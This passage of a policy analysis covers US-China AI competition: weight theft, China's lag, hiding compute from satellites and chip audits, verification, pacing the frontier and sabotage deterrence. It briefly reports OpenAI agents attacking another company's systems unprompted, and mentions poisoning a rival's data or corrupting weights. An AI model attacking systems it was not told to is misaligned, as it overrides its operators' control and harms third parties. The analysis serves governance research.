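Running the model can be cheap. AISI ran several open and closed models through The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests. In October 2026, Epoch found that the newer GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

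AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders with early access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a state that has downloaded one keeps it even if relations with China break down or Beijing bans further releases.

Without new open releases, though, a state behind the frontier would have to do its own work to improve the model it had downloaded. The model might help with that work. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 was the first model to help with its own training (CNAS, 2026). The better models become at AI research, the more useful a single download is.

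### Stealing the weights

Stealing a frontier model would immediately cut a state's lag to almost nothing, but the gain lasts only if the state can also steal later models or has laboratories good enough to build on the stolen one. China, which has experienced AI teams, would therefore gain more from one theft than a country without them.

The security a developer needs depends on who might try to steal its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defines a security level for each class. A developer reaches a level if its defences would probably stop most attackers in the corresponding class.

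| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker after easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber service on an ordinary operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
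| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The steps between security levels are very uneven. An attacker at the top level has a hundred times the budget of one at the level below, along with intelligence networks that took decades to build and legal protection at home. Few governments could mount such an operation, and only against a handful of targets. SL4 might be enough for a model that a foreign service finds useful, while SL5 is meant for one that a leading state wants more than almost anything else.

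Frontier weights could easily become such a target. The Blueprint for a multinational project estimates that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, so stealing the weights would be cheaper than training the model even if the theft cost $1 billion, and it would also save time. A company can't match that attacker with its own security budget, and RAND expected developers to need government help to reach the top security level. "Secure against states" is too vague for a threat model, because defences that stop a routine state operation may fail once a national leader makes the theft a priority.

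### Is China closing in?

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that America's lead might have collapsed. Kimi K3 had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, and it cost 40 per cent less. War on the Rocks cites Stanford's finding that the best American model's lead on Arena had shrunk from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the overall gap at around 3 per cent in October, the smallest on record.

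Percentages like these are easy to misread because Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If the leader had 1,500 points, a 2.7 per cent gap would be about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answers about 56 per cent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. People also can't easily judge from a short answer whether a model could carry out a long task. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It did beat GLM-5.2, so the best open models had improved.

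In a December 2026 critique, Qian argues that benchmarks have consistently shown China months behind. According to Qian, people who expect it to catch up usually point instead to its researchers, electricity or data, and assume that these will soon lead to better models.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is little use without advanced chips. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Surveillance gives the state plenty of raw data, but developers increasingly need specialised material for the later stages of training. Qian cites an estimate that those stages will take 55 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. China's industry for producing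 this specialised material is young, but Beren doesn't see this as a lasting obstacle, since China has plenty of experts who could write the material.

She also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that anxiety about losing drives the debate more than any measurement does.

Her critique is convincing against the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, but it is less reassuring about what China can do. A follower that stays seven months behind for two years has improved as fast as the leader, and if its model is good enough to run a cyber campaign, the victims gain little from an American lab having a better one. However, the steady lag doesn't show that China could keep pace without American chips and models to learn from.

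### How to tell whether the lag is growing

Most published figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is today. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if both sides keep their pace. If the November rule slows Chinese training, the slowdown will appear late in the backward-looking figure, because developers may have done much of the training for early 2027 releases before the rule took effect.

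The most useful measurement would be the date when a Chinese model first matches a particular American one on private tests. Claude Fable 5.2 is a good target. In late November 2026 it led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. A Chinese model should match Fable 5.2 by about the end of June 2027 if the lag is seven months, or by about the end of August if it is nine. A match in spring would suggest the lag is shrinking, and no match by autumn would suggest it is growing. Kimi K4 should be released at about the right time to be tested.

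CAISI could run this comparison with its unpublished tests, giving both models the same number of tokens. One late release could be due to chance, so it should repeat the comparison with several American models from different months. It should also try to find out which chips the Chinese developer used. If the first model to match Fable 5.2 was trained entirely on Huawei chips, export controls would have lost much of their power to slow China down. If it was trained on rented Nvidia chips in Europe, the November rule would only have moved the training elsewhere.

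## Whether a large state programme can be hidden

Published estimates of China's lag are based on models that outsiders can test, so they would miss a model that a government trained and used in secret. A covert programme is a state programme whose existence or scale the government hides from other states. Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity and skilled people, all of which leave traces, while running a stolen or downloaded model on a few servers leaves almost none.

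### What each source can show

Outsiders want to know whether a rival's programme exists, how large it is, what its models can do and what they are for. No single source covers all of this. The table lists the sources from most public to most secret.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing records, patents and papers | Purpose, and sometimes which models a service uses | Classified purchases, and whether a product worked |
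| Tests of released models | Capability | Models that a government keeps to itself |
| Chip sales and ownership | The stock of chips a country could draw on | Smuggled chips, and what owners do with theirs |
| Satellite images and power records | Existence and rough scale of large sites | Small sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Signals intelligence | Possibly all four, if a service can read the right messages | Isolated networks and things nobody writes down |
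| Human sources | Purpose, capability and plans | Whatever the source doesn't know or lies about |

Public documents are often the best evidence of a programme's purpose. The Chinese military's notice about "intelligent penetration" showed what the buyer wanted, which a picture of a data centre could not. Purchases can also show where chips end up. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted AI chips, according to a headline in the Hoover Institution's list of China news. But governments can stop publishing such documents, and the 9,000 Chinese military requests from 2023 and 2024 are no longer online.

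A sudden lack of published research can be a sign of a secret state programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A similar gap in AI publications would be harder to interpret today, because AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

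Tests of released models can give a rough idea of scale as well as capability. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two ways to estimate the country's computing power. One adds up every chip that China has made, bought or smuggled, and the other estimates how much computing its developers must need to train and run their models. If the second figure were much higher than the first, analysts would know they had missed some chips. Analysts could not test a secret model that a government never released.

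Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and electronic emissions, could reveal far more, but outsiders can't judge how well it works because agencies don't publish their results. The Institute for Progress recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation, which suggests it considers existing methods inadequate.

Human sources have the best historical record of revealing secret programmes, including the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, but they can be badly wrong. An Iraqi informant's invented account of mobile biological weapons laboratories became part of the American case for war in 2003. A false report of a secret AI programme could likewise push a government into starting its own.

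### Counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures, the most complete public ones, to work out how many chips could be hidden. There are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them (78 per cent) to the companies that own them, and identified the data centres that hold about 3 million (15 per cent of the total). At least 12.7 million chips therefore have a known owner but no publicly identified building.

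Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a determined search would find more. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) has similar coverage, with over 500 systems, an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of all that exist.

That leaves about 4.5 million chips that Epoch couldn't trace to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would account for most of these, leaving roughly a million. They treat that as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is generous because one government would have to own all the remaining chips and run them together to reach it.

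The limit also rests on the assumption that a chip with a known owner is accounted for. This assumption is weak when a state is hiding something, because a company can own chips and let its government use them. A secret training run in one of Alibaba's or Microsoft's data centres would not change the ownership figures. Tracing chips therefore limits how much hardware a state can hide, but does little to rule out secret work on known hardware.

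Chips can be smuggled in large numbers even when a powerful government is looking for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through the end of 2025 in violation of US export controls. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half of the median estimate of 660,000 is inferred. The chips probably went to many buyers, so the figure is not evidence of a single hidden cluster.

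The 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, by Strider, a company that sells intelligence based on public records, counts 750 exaflops in China's AI data centres, or about 750,000 H100-equivalents if Strider measured it at the precision developers normally use for training. The two figures may differ because they cover different dates and kinds of chip, but they are more than a million H100-equivalents apart. Analysts that uncertain about the national total would not notice that 100,000 were missing.

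A state programme with a million H100-equivalents would be formidable. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic probably had slightly more than that at the end of 2025, though the estimate is uncertain.

### Where satellites stop working

States check on each other with their own remote intelligence tools, called national technical means. Satellites are the best known of these, and they need no permission from the country below. Aircraft need access to that country's airspace, and obtaining power records requires the cooperation of its electricity companies, so neither is much use against a rival that refuses to help.

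Analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. At that size, the cooling equipment looks far too large for the building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

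The 10-megawatt figure rests on one test of a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Nobody was trying to hide these facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They conclude that nobody can rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

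The megawatt threshold will also correspond to more computing power as chips improve. An H100 with its share of the supporting equipment uses about a kilowatt. Berg and Ho's figures for a national project work out to about 270 watts per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site could hold around 36,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

Finding a large data centre is easier than knowing what it does. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Factories and paper mills also use large amounts of power around the clock.

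False alarms would be a problem in a wide search. Suppose that analysts scan 100,000 large buildings, one of which is a secret AI site, and that their software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. They would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms along with the real site. Satellites are therefore most useful in combination with other sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on building permits and company announcements, which it describes as unreliable on their own.

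### Why detection fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of any limit on AI into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from going anywhere else, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that as dangerous models need less computing power, finding hidden chips will be the first task to become impossible.

Watching known chips doesn't get much harder, because inspectors can monitor each chip separately and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole building. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Halting production would be drastic but possible. Finding hidden chips is harder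 because inspectors have to search an entire country for buildings they don't know about, and small buildings far outnumber large ones.

The next table shows what this means for training if each H100 runs for about nine and a half months, performs $10^{15}$ operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Training it could do | Chance of finding it by satellite |
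|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $10^{27}$ FLOP | Good, unless the state conceals it well |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $10^{26}$ FLOP | Fairly good without concealment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Almost none |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a compute limit above which training would be illegal. Two put the limit at $10^{27}$ FLOP, one at $10^{25}$ and one at $10^{24}$. Satellites could help enforce the highest limit but could do little about the lowest, which a state could break by running a container of chips for long enough.

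A site with 1,000 H100s could repeat the training run behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of the better open models of early 2026, in about five and a half months. A state would not need to hide that particular run, since anyone can download the model, but it could do a run of the same size at a site too small for satellites to detect reliably.

Better algorithms make the problem worse. If a dangerous model needs $N_0$ chips today, the smallest site that satellites can reliably find has $N^*$ chips, and the number needed falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then the time until the work fits in an undetectable site is

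$$t = \frac{\log(N_0/N^*)}{\log g}$$

Barnett cites estimates of $g$ between three and 60. With $N_0$ at 100,000 and $N^*$ at 10,000, a $g$ of three gives a little over two years and a $g$ of 60 gives about seven months. If inspectors could reliably find sites of 1,000 chips, both times would double. Better satellites would therefore delay the point at which a state could hide a programme, but not prevent it.

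If every new chip stayed under control, inspectors would have to search only for chips that a state had hidden before an agreement began. Those chips would gradually break or become obsolete. Each year without controls on new chips adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

Research is harder to detect than hardware, because a few dozen people testing ideas on small models don't need an unusual building. Six of the eight proposals would track chip production, but only two would monitor where AI researchers work. But researchers at MIRI, the institute behind Barnett's paper, share his view that few people have the necessary knowledge. If a dozen famous researchers suddenly stopped publishing or changed jobs, it would attract attention, though a government could recruit capable people who are unknown abroad.

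### Data centres on the seabed

Some analysts worry that states could hide computing power under the sea, where neither ordinary nor radar satellites can see it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. They conclude that a rich and determined state could do it, but that this is less likely than hiding the same equipment on land.

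Existing underwater data centres are much smaller than the hidden cluster would be. Microsoft's best-known capsule, which sat on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, held 864 servers and used 240 kilowatts. Teague et al. estimate that the hidden cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, over 600 times as much. Power and cooling would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry larger loads and cold water is plentiful.

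Maintenance would be the main difficulty. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers in Microsoft's capsule failed, but repairing any of them would have meant raising the whole capsule. Large training runs need constant attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. A state could install many spare parts and connections in advance, but this would be expensive and slow.

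Once an undersea site was running, satellites probably would not detect its heat, and underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of it, usually inside the other country's territorial waters. Its sound also resembles that of wind farms and other electrical equipment at sea. Such a site is easiest to detect during construction and repairs. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure-resistant hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, so monitors can watch both the shipyards and the ships.

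### The hidden project in "AI 2040"

The most detailed public estimate of a covert AI programme comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a prediction, but it had to consider how much China might hide.

The scenario assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both sides are competent. The estimate, with 80 per cent confidence, is that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence of cheating. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. In one branch, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with around 200 million in the world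 at the start of 2029. That is 0.25 per cent of the total, or 0.5 per cent of the half that goes to AI research and development.

The median is close to the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for today. This is only weak confirmation, because the median is a forecast for a much larger industry and theirs is a rough count of present stocks. "Unambiguous" is a demanding standard, and American officials might have strong suspicions, and could act on them, long before they had proof. The scenario's writers disagreed about covert projects and say they remain substantially uncertain, but they think it very likely that somebody would detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents.

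The project's likely electricity use supports that judgement. It would need about 500 megawatts with H100s, and nearly 140 even at the efficiency Berg and Ho forecast. Satellites can detect a single site that uses much less than either amount. The state would have to convince observers that the site was something else, or spread the chips across many sites, which would slow the work and mean more people knew about it.

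Half a million H100-equivalents may be a tiny share of the world's computing power in 2029, but it is a lot compared with what recent models have used. The largest training run when Berg and Ho were writing in 2025 had used about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the hidden project could repeat it in just over three weeks. People have argued at length about whether the project could do something much more dangerous.

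### Could better algorithms make up for few chips?

According to the scenario, a covert project would make slow progress because AI research depends on computing power. With fewer chips, researchers can test fewer ideas and train only smaller models. The scenario also calls for most progress during the agreement to come from adding computing power, because new algorithms, unlike new data centres, can leak to a covert project.

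The weakness of the *AI 2040* scenario is that it also requires companies to publish all their AI research. At one point, researchers discover a way for models to keep learning after release, and everyone reads about it immediately. The discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Such an idea might help the hidden researchers more than another 100,000 chips would.

Critics replied online that somebody will probably find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. One of them quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks progress depends mainly on researchers experimenting with small models. He expects that once they find the right approach, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train a superintelligence. In that case, searching for large data centres would not reliably find them.

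Another critic compared the hidden chips with human brains. If a brain performs about a quadrillion operations a second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could match the raw processing of at least 1.5 million brains. This argument is weak by itself, because estimates of the brain's speed vary enormously and nobody knows how to make a chip use its operations as well as a brain does. But it does show that physics does not obviously prevent a hidden cluster from being very capable.

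One participant on the other side claimed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it brings large improvements only with a lot of computing power. If so, a covert project could read every published paper and still get little from most of them. Some improvements are also hard to copy from a paper, such as huge collections of practice tasks for training a model, or software written for particular chips. The participant gave no source for the 90 per cent figure, and the dispute depends heavily on it.

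The Institute for Progress's reasoning about China's lag allows a rough estimate. Without distillation, a project with 0.5 per cent of the leaders' computing power, a disadvantage of 200 times, would be behind by

$$13 \times \frac{\log 200}{\log 16} \approx 25\ \text{months}$$

With Barnett's range for algorithmic progress instead, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would take between 1.3 and 4.8 years. These calculations extrapolate a pattern from one range to another, and a secret project would also struggle to hire people and buy equipment. The project would probably stay more than two years behind the leaders as long as they kept advancing, unless somebody made a breakthrough that worked at small scale.

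A covert project's lag matters less if the leaders stop. A project two years behind the frontier reaches a given level of danger two years after the leaders, and it can overtake competitors who have paused. The danger from the same hidden capacity therefore depends on the policies in place. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little strategic advantage if others continued to build data centres. If the world had dismantled its chip industry, the hidden project might make its methods ten or even 100 times as efficient over a decade, while everyone else made no progress.

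A supporter of dismantling the industry disagreed. He thought there was a more than 70 per cent chance that spies would expose a covert project, and pointed out that the hidden chips would probably wear out in about five years with no way to replace them. Even a successful project would need factories, robots and weapons to turn a model into military power, and other countries would notice those. That argument works well for conventional weapons but less well for cyberattacks, which a state can launch from computers it already has.

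### Checks that overlap

A country that agrees to inspections is much easier to monitor than one that doesn't. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check, partly because frontier AI requires it. Inspectors would have to establish that declared data centres are being used as their owners say, and that nobody is running large amounts of AI computing elsewhere.

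One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use six largely independent layers of verification. The first relies on security features built into the chips, and two others use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The remaining three depend on people, for example through programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers. The proposal's designers expect that any one layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully built it, so using several would provide a margin for error. Much of the chip technology does not yet exist in a form that a suspicious rival would trust.

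Several imperfect checks can together be hard to evade. If six independent checks each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be $0.5^6$, or about 1.6 per cent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that no single method is foolproof, but a combination can cover the weaknesses of each.

The calculation is too optimistic for chips that a state hid before the system began, because they would have no monitoring devices attached. Detection would then depend mainly on the three layers that rely on people, and the chance that all three miss the violation rises to 12.5 per cent. These layers are also not fully independent, because a government that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

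The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in known data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's pessimism about hidden sites, since inspectors can check a declared building long before they can prove that no undeclared one exists.

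### Tests that would narrow the uncertainty

A government could test satellite detection on its own territory without involving a rival. It would give a neutral referee a list of data centres there of different sizes, including some that engineers had tried to disguise. A separate team of analysts would search for them and report how many they found and how many ordinary buildings they flagged by mistake. If there were 29 sites of a certain size and the team found them all, that would be evidence, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that it could detect at least 90 per cent of similar sites. The government could publish the success rate for each size and keep the methods secret.

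A census of chips would help even more. An auditor could compare manufacturers' sales records with large owners' inventories. If this reduced the number of unaccounted-for chips from a million to 50,000, the largest possible hidden cluster would shrink by a factor of 20. Inspectors would still have to visit some of the buildings to check that the chips were there and being used as the owner claimed.

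A different experiment would test the argument about algorithms. Researchers could train models with the same small amount of compute, say $10^{24}$ FLOP, using the best published methods from each of the past five years, then repeat the comparison with 100 times more compute. If the small models improved nearly as much as the large ones, a covert project could make up for much of its shortage of chips by reading other people's research. If most of the improvement appeared only in the large models, inspectors could concentrate on finding large clusters. Researchers would still have to repeat the experiment regularly, because a single new method could change the result.

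## What governments do about a rival's programme

A government that finds or suspects a rival's AI programme can try to stay ahead of it, threaten to disable it, or negotiate limits on both sides. The United States relies mainly on staying ahead, though it has also started talking to China about AI. Some strategists think both countries' programmes already face the threat of sabotage.

### Slowing down by as much as the lead

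*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives two reasons for AI companies to slow down: AI has begun to help build its own successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems without being told to. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators working inside each company would confirm this. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits with each other, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

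Without that last agreement, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow down more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Suppose the United States is $L$ months ahead and then advances at a fraction $r$ of China's pace. Its lead will last

$$T = \frac{L}{1-r}$$

months. With a lead of seven months, roughly what Epoch AI measured, and half of China's pace, that is 14 months. The United States would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so it would gain seven months for safety work. Slowing down more gently would spread those seven months over a longer period but would not add to them.

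Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but America's present lead over China is too short to allow that delay. He therefore wants to widen it. Anthropic says tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about the time he needs. The calculation may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

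Anthropic's figure is an estimate of what is achievable, and doesn't commit anyone to slow down once the lead reaches that size. Qian quotes Amodei's aim of keeping the lead "as large as possible", and infers from American policy that the working answer to how large the lead should be is "the larger, the better". She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how long it should last, and how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination.

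*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". Anyone who believes that will be unwilling to give up any of their lead, however large it is.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is in computing power. He puts that advantage at nine to one, between Epoch's estimate of about five to one and the Institute for Progress's 16 to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which he estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) if their models were equally good. The American laboratory could therefore match its competitor's speed with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety work or customers.

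China could cancel this advantage by pooling the chips of four such laboratories, unless American companies pooled theirs too. Parrack also concedes that the lead isn't real if China can steal the weights. But he makes a good point that rushing causes delays too. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems to.

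In a follow-up essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first, and he backed three bills meant to slow China's progress. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi thinks Amodei underestimates the American lead. Zvi also doubts that China would advance the frontier much further after catching up.

Beijing criticised the first essay rather than taking it as an offer of restraint. According to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, the state newspaper Global Times called it a veiled appeal to contain China, and a foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance. China's minister of state security had just described Claude and an OpenAI cyber model as weapons.

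Chip controls may also be the wrong way to make a laggard more careful. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, applies a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader and a laggard each decide whether to race. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the prize, doubts about whether the prize exists, and the harm from losing control. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints, as Amodei fears. In the model, this ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and a chip shortage does not have the same effect. If that is right, showing Beijing evidence of American accidents could slow it down more than another export rule would.

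### Threatening to disable the programme

A country that falls far behind a rival in AI has a reason to interfere with the rival's programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival approach superintelligence unopposed. If the rival lost control of its system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not start such a project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

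A state could start by spying on a rival's AI programme, then secretly degrade a training run, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, or openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. If that failed, it could bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI on the grounds that satellites could easily see the site and China would not wait for the project to succeed.

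MAIM works as a chain of conditions. The rival has to see the programme, judge it dangerous in time and be able to disable it, and the government running the programme has to believe that the rival will act. How strong the chain must be depends on what that government hopes to win. If it expects to gain $V$ by finishing and to lose $C$ if someone disables the programme, the threat deters it only when the chance of sabotage, $p$, satisfies

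$$p > \frac{V}{V+C}$$

If leaders would gain as much from winning the AI race as they would lose from sabotage, a chance of successful sabotage above 50 per cent is enough to deter them. If they value victory at nine times what they could lose, the chance must exceed 90 per cent. Suppose a rival has an 80 per cent chance of success at each of three steps: detecting the project, assessing it and disabling it. The chance that all three succeed is about 51 per cent, which is just enough in the first case and far too little in the second. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is therefore less able to restrain American and Chinese leaders if they value winning far more than what they could lose.

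### Seeing it and judging it in time

Satellites can find large data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states' AI progress will be harder for rivals to observe than the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal assumes. States can miss a dangerous programme or mistake a harmless one for a threat, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely.

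An intelligence service might watch 20 large projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. A sensitive warning system that catches the real one 90 per cent of the time but also flags 10 per cent of the others would raise, on average, about two false alarms for every true one. A stricter system might flag only 1 per cent of the harmless projects but catch the real one half the time. A false alarm in a search for hidden buildings wastes an inspector's day, but under MAIM it could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centre.

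Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to help, and say a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing the rival's secrets. They admit this is speculative. It would also need the rival's consent, which makes it closer to a treaty than to a regime that arises by default.

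Deciding when to act is harder still. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption, that others can detect and interrupt some level of progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. The obvious warning sign would be AI systems taking over the development of their successors. But according to The New Indian Express, a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The change may also be gradual, and Amodei says it is already starting across the industry. A state waiting for a clear line might therefore discover that its rival crossed it months ago.

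### Disabling it and being believed

The case for MAIM is stronger on how a state could attack a rival's project. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore think a state could disable a project without bombs, for example by poisoning its data or corrupting its weights.

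Disabling a project permanently is harder. A state can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and spread its chips over many sites, so an attack may delay the project by only months. As hardware and algorithms improve, a programme will also need fewer chips and be a smaller target. For this reason, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that any regime relying on such attacks would be temporary.

Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which helps saboteurs avoid detection, but a government that blames bad luck will try again. In a tense standoff, a government might also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack, which is more dangerous.

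The threat may also fail because leaders don't take it seriously. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM works only if the people who matter already believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". The Cold War powers had seen what a nuclear bomb does, but nobody has seen a state destroy a rival's AI project. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI's *AI and International Security*. None was confident of predicting how AI would change security or of knowing the best course, and one described "a visceral belief gap". A threat to bomb a data centre is also harder to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because the state making it would have to strike first.

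Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to settle the steps of escalation in advance, build data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. Wildeford remains sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case, and that stabilising measures could turn this tendency into deterrence.

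That is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that the result would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of escalation. It also identifies a danger that the comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out. States in a standoff would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals, and training for those traits could make the systems more inclined to seek power.

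### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

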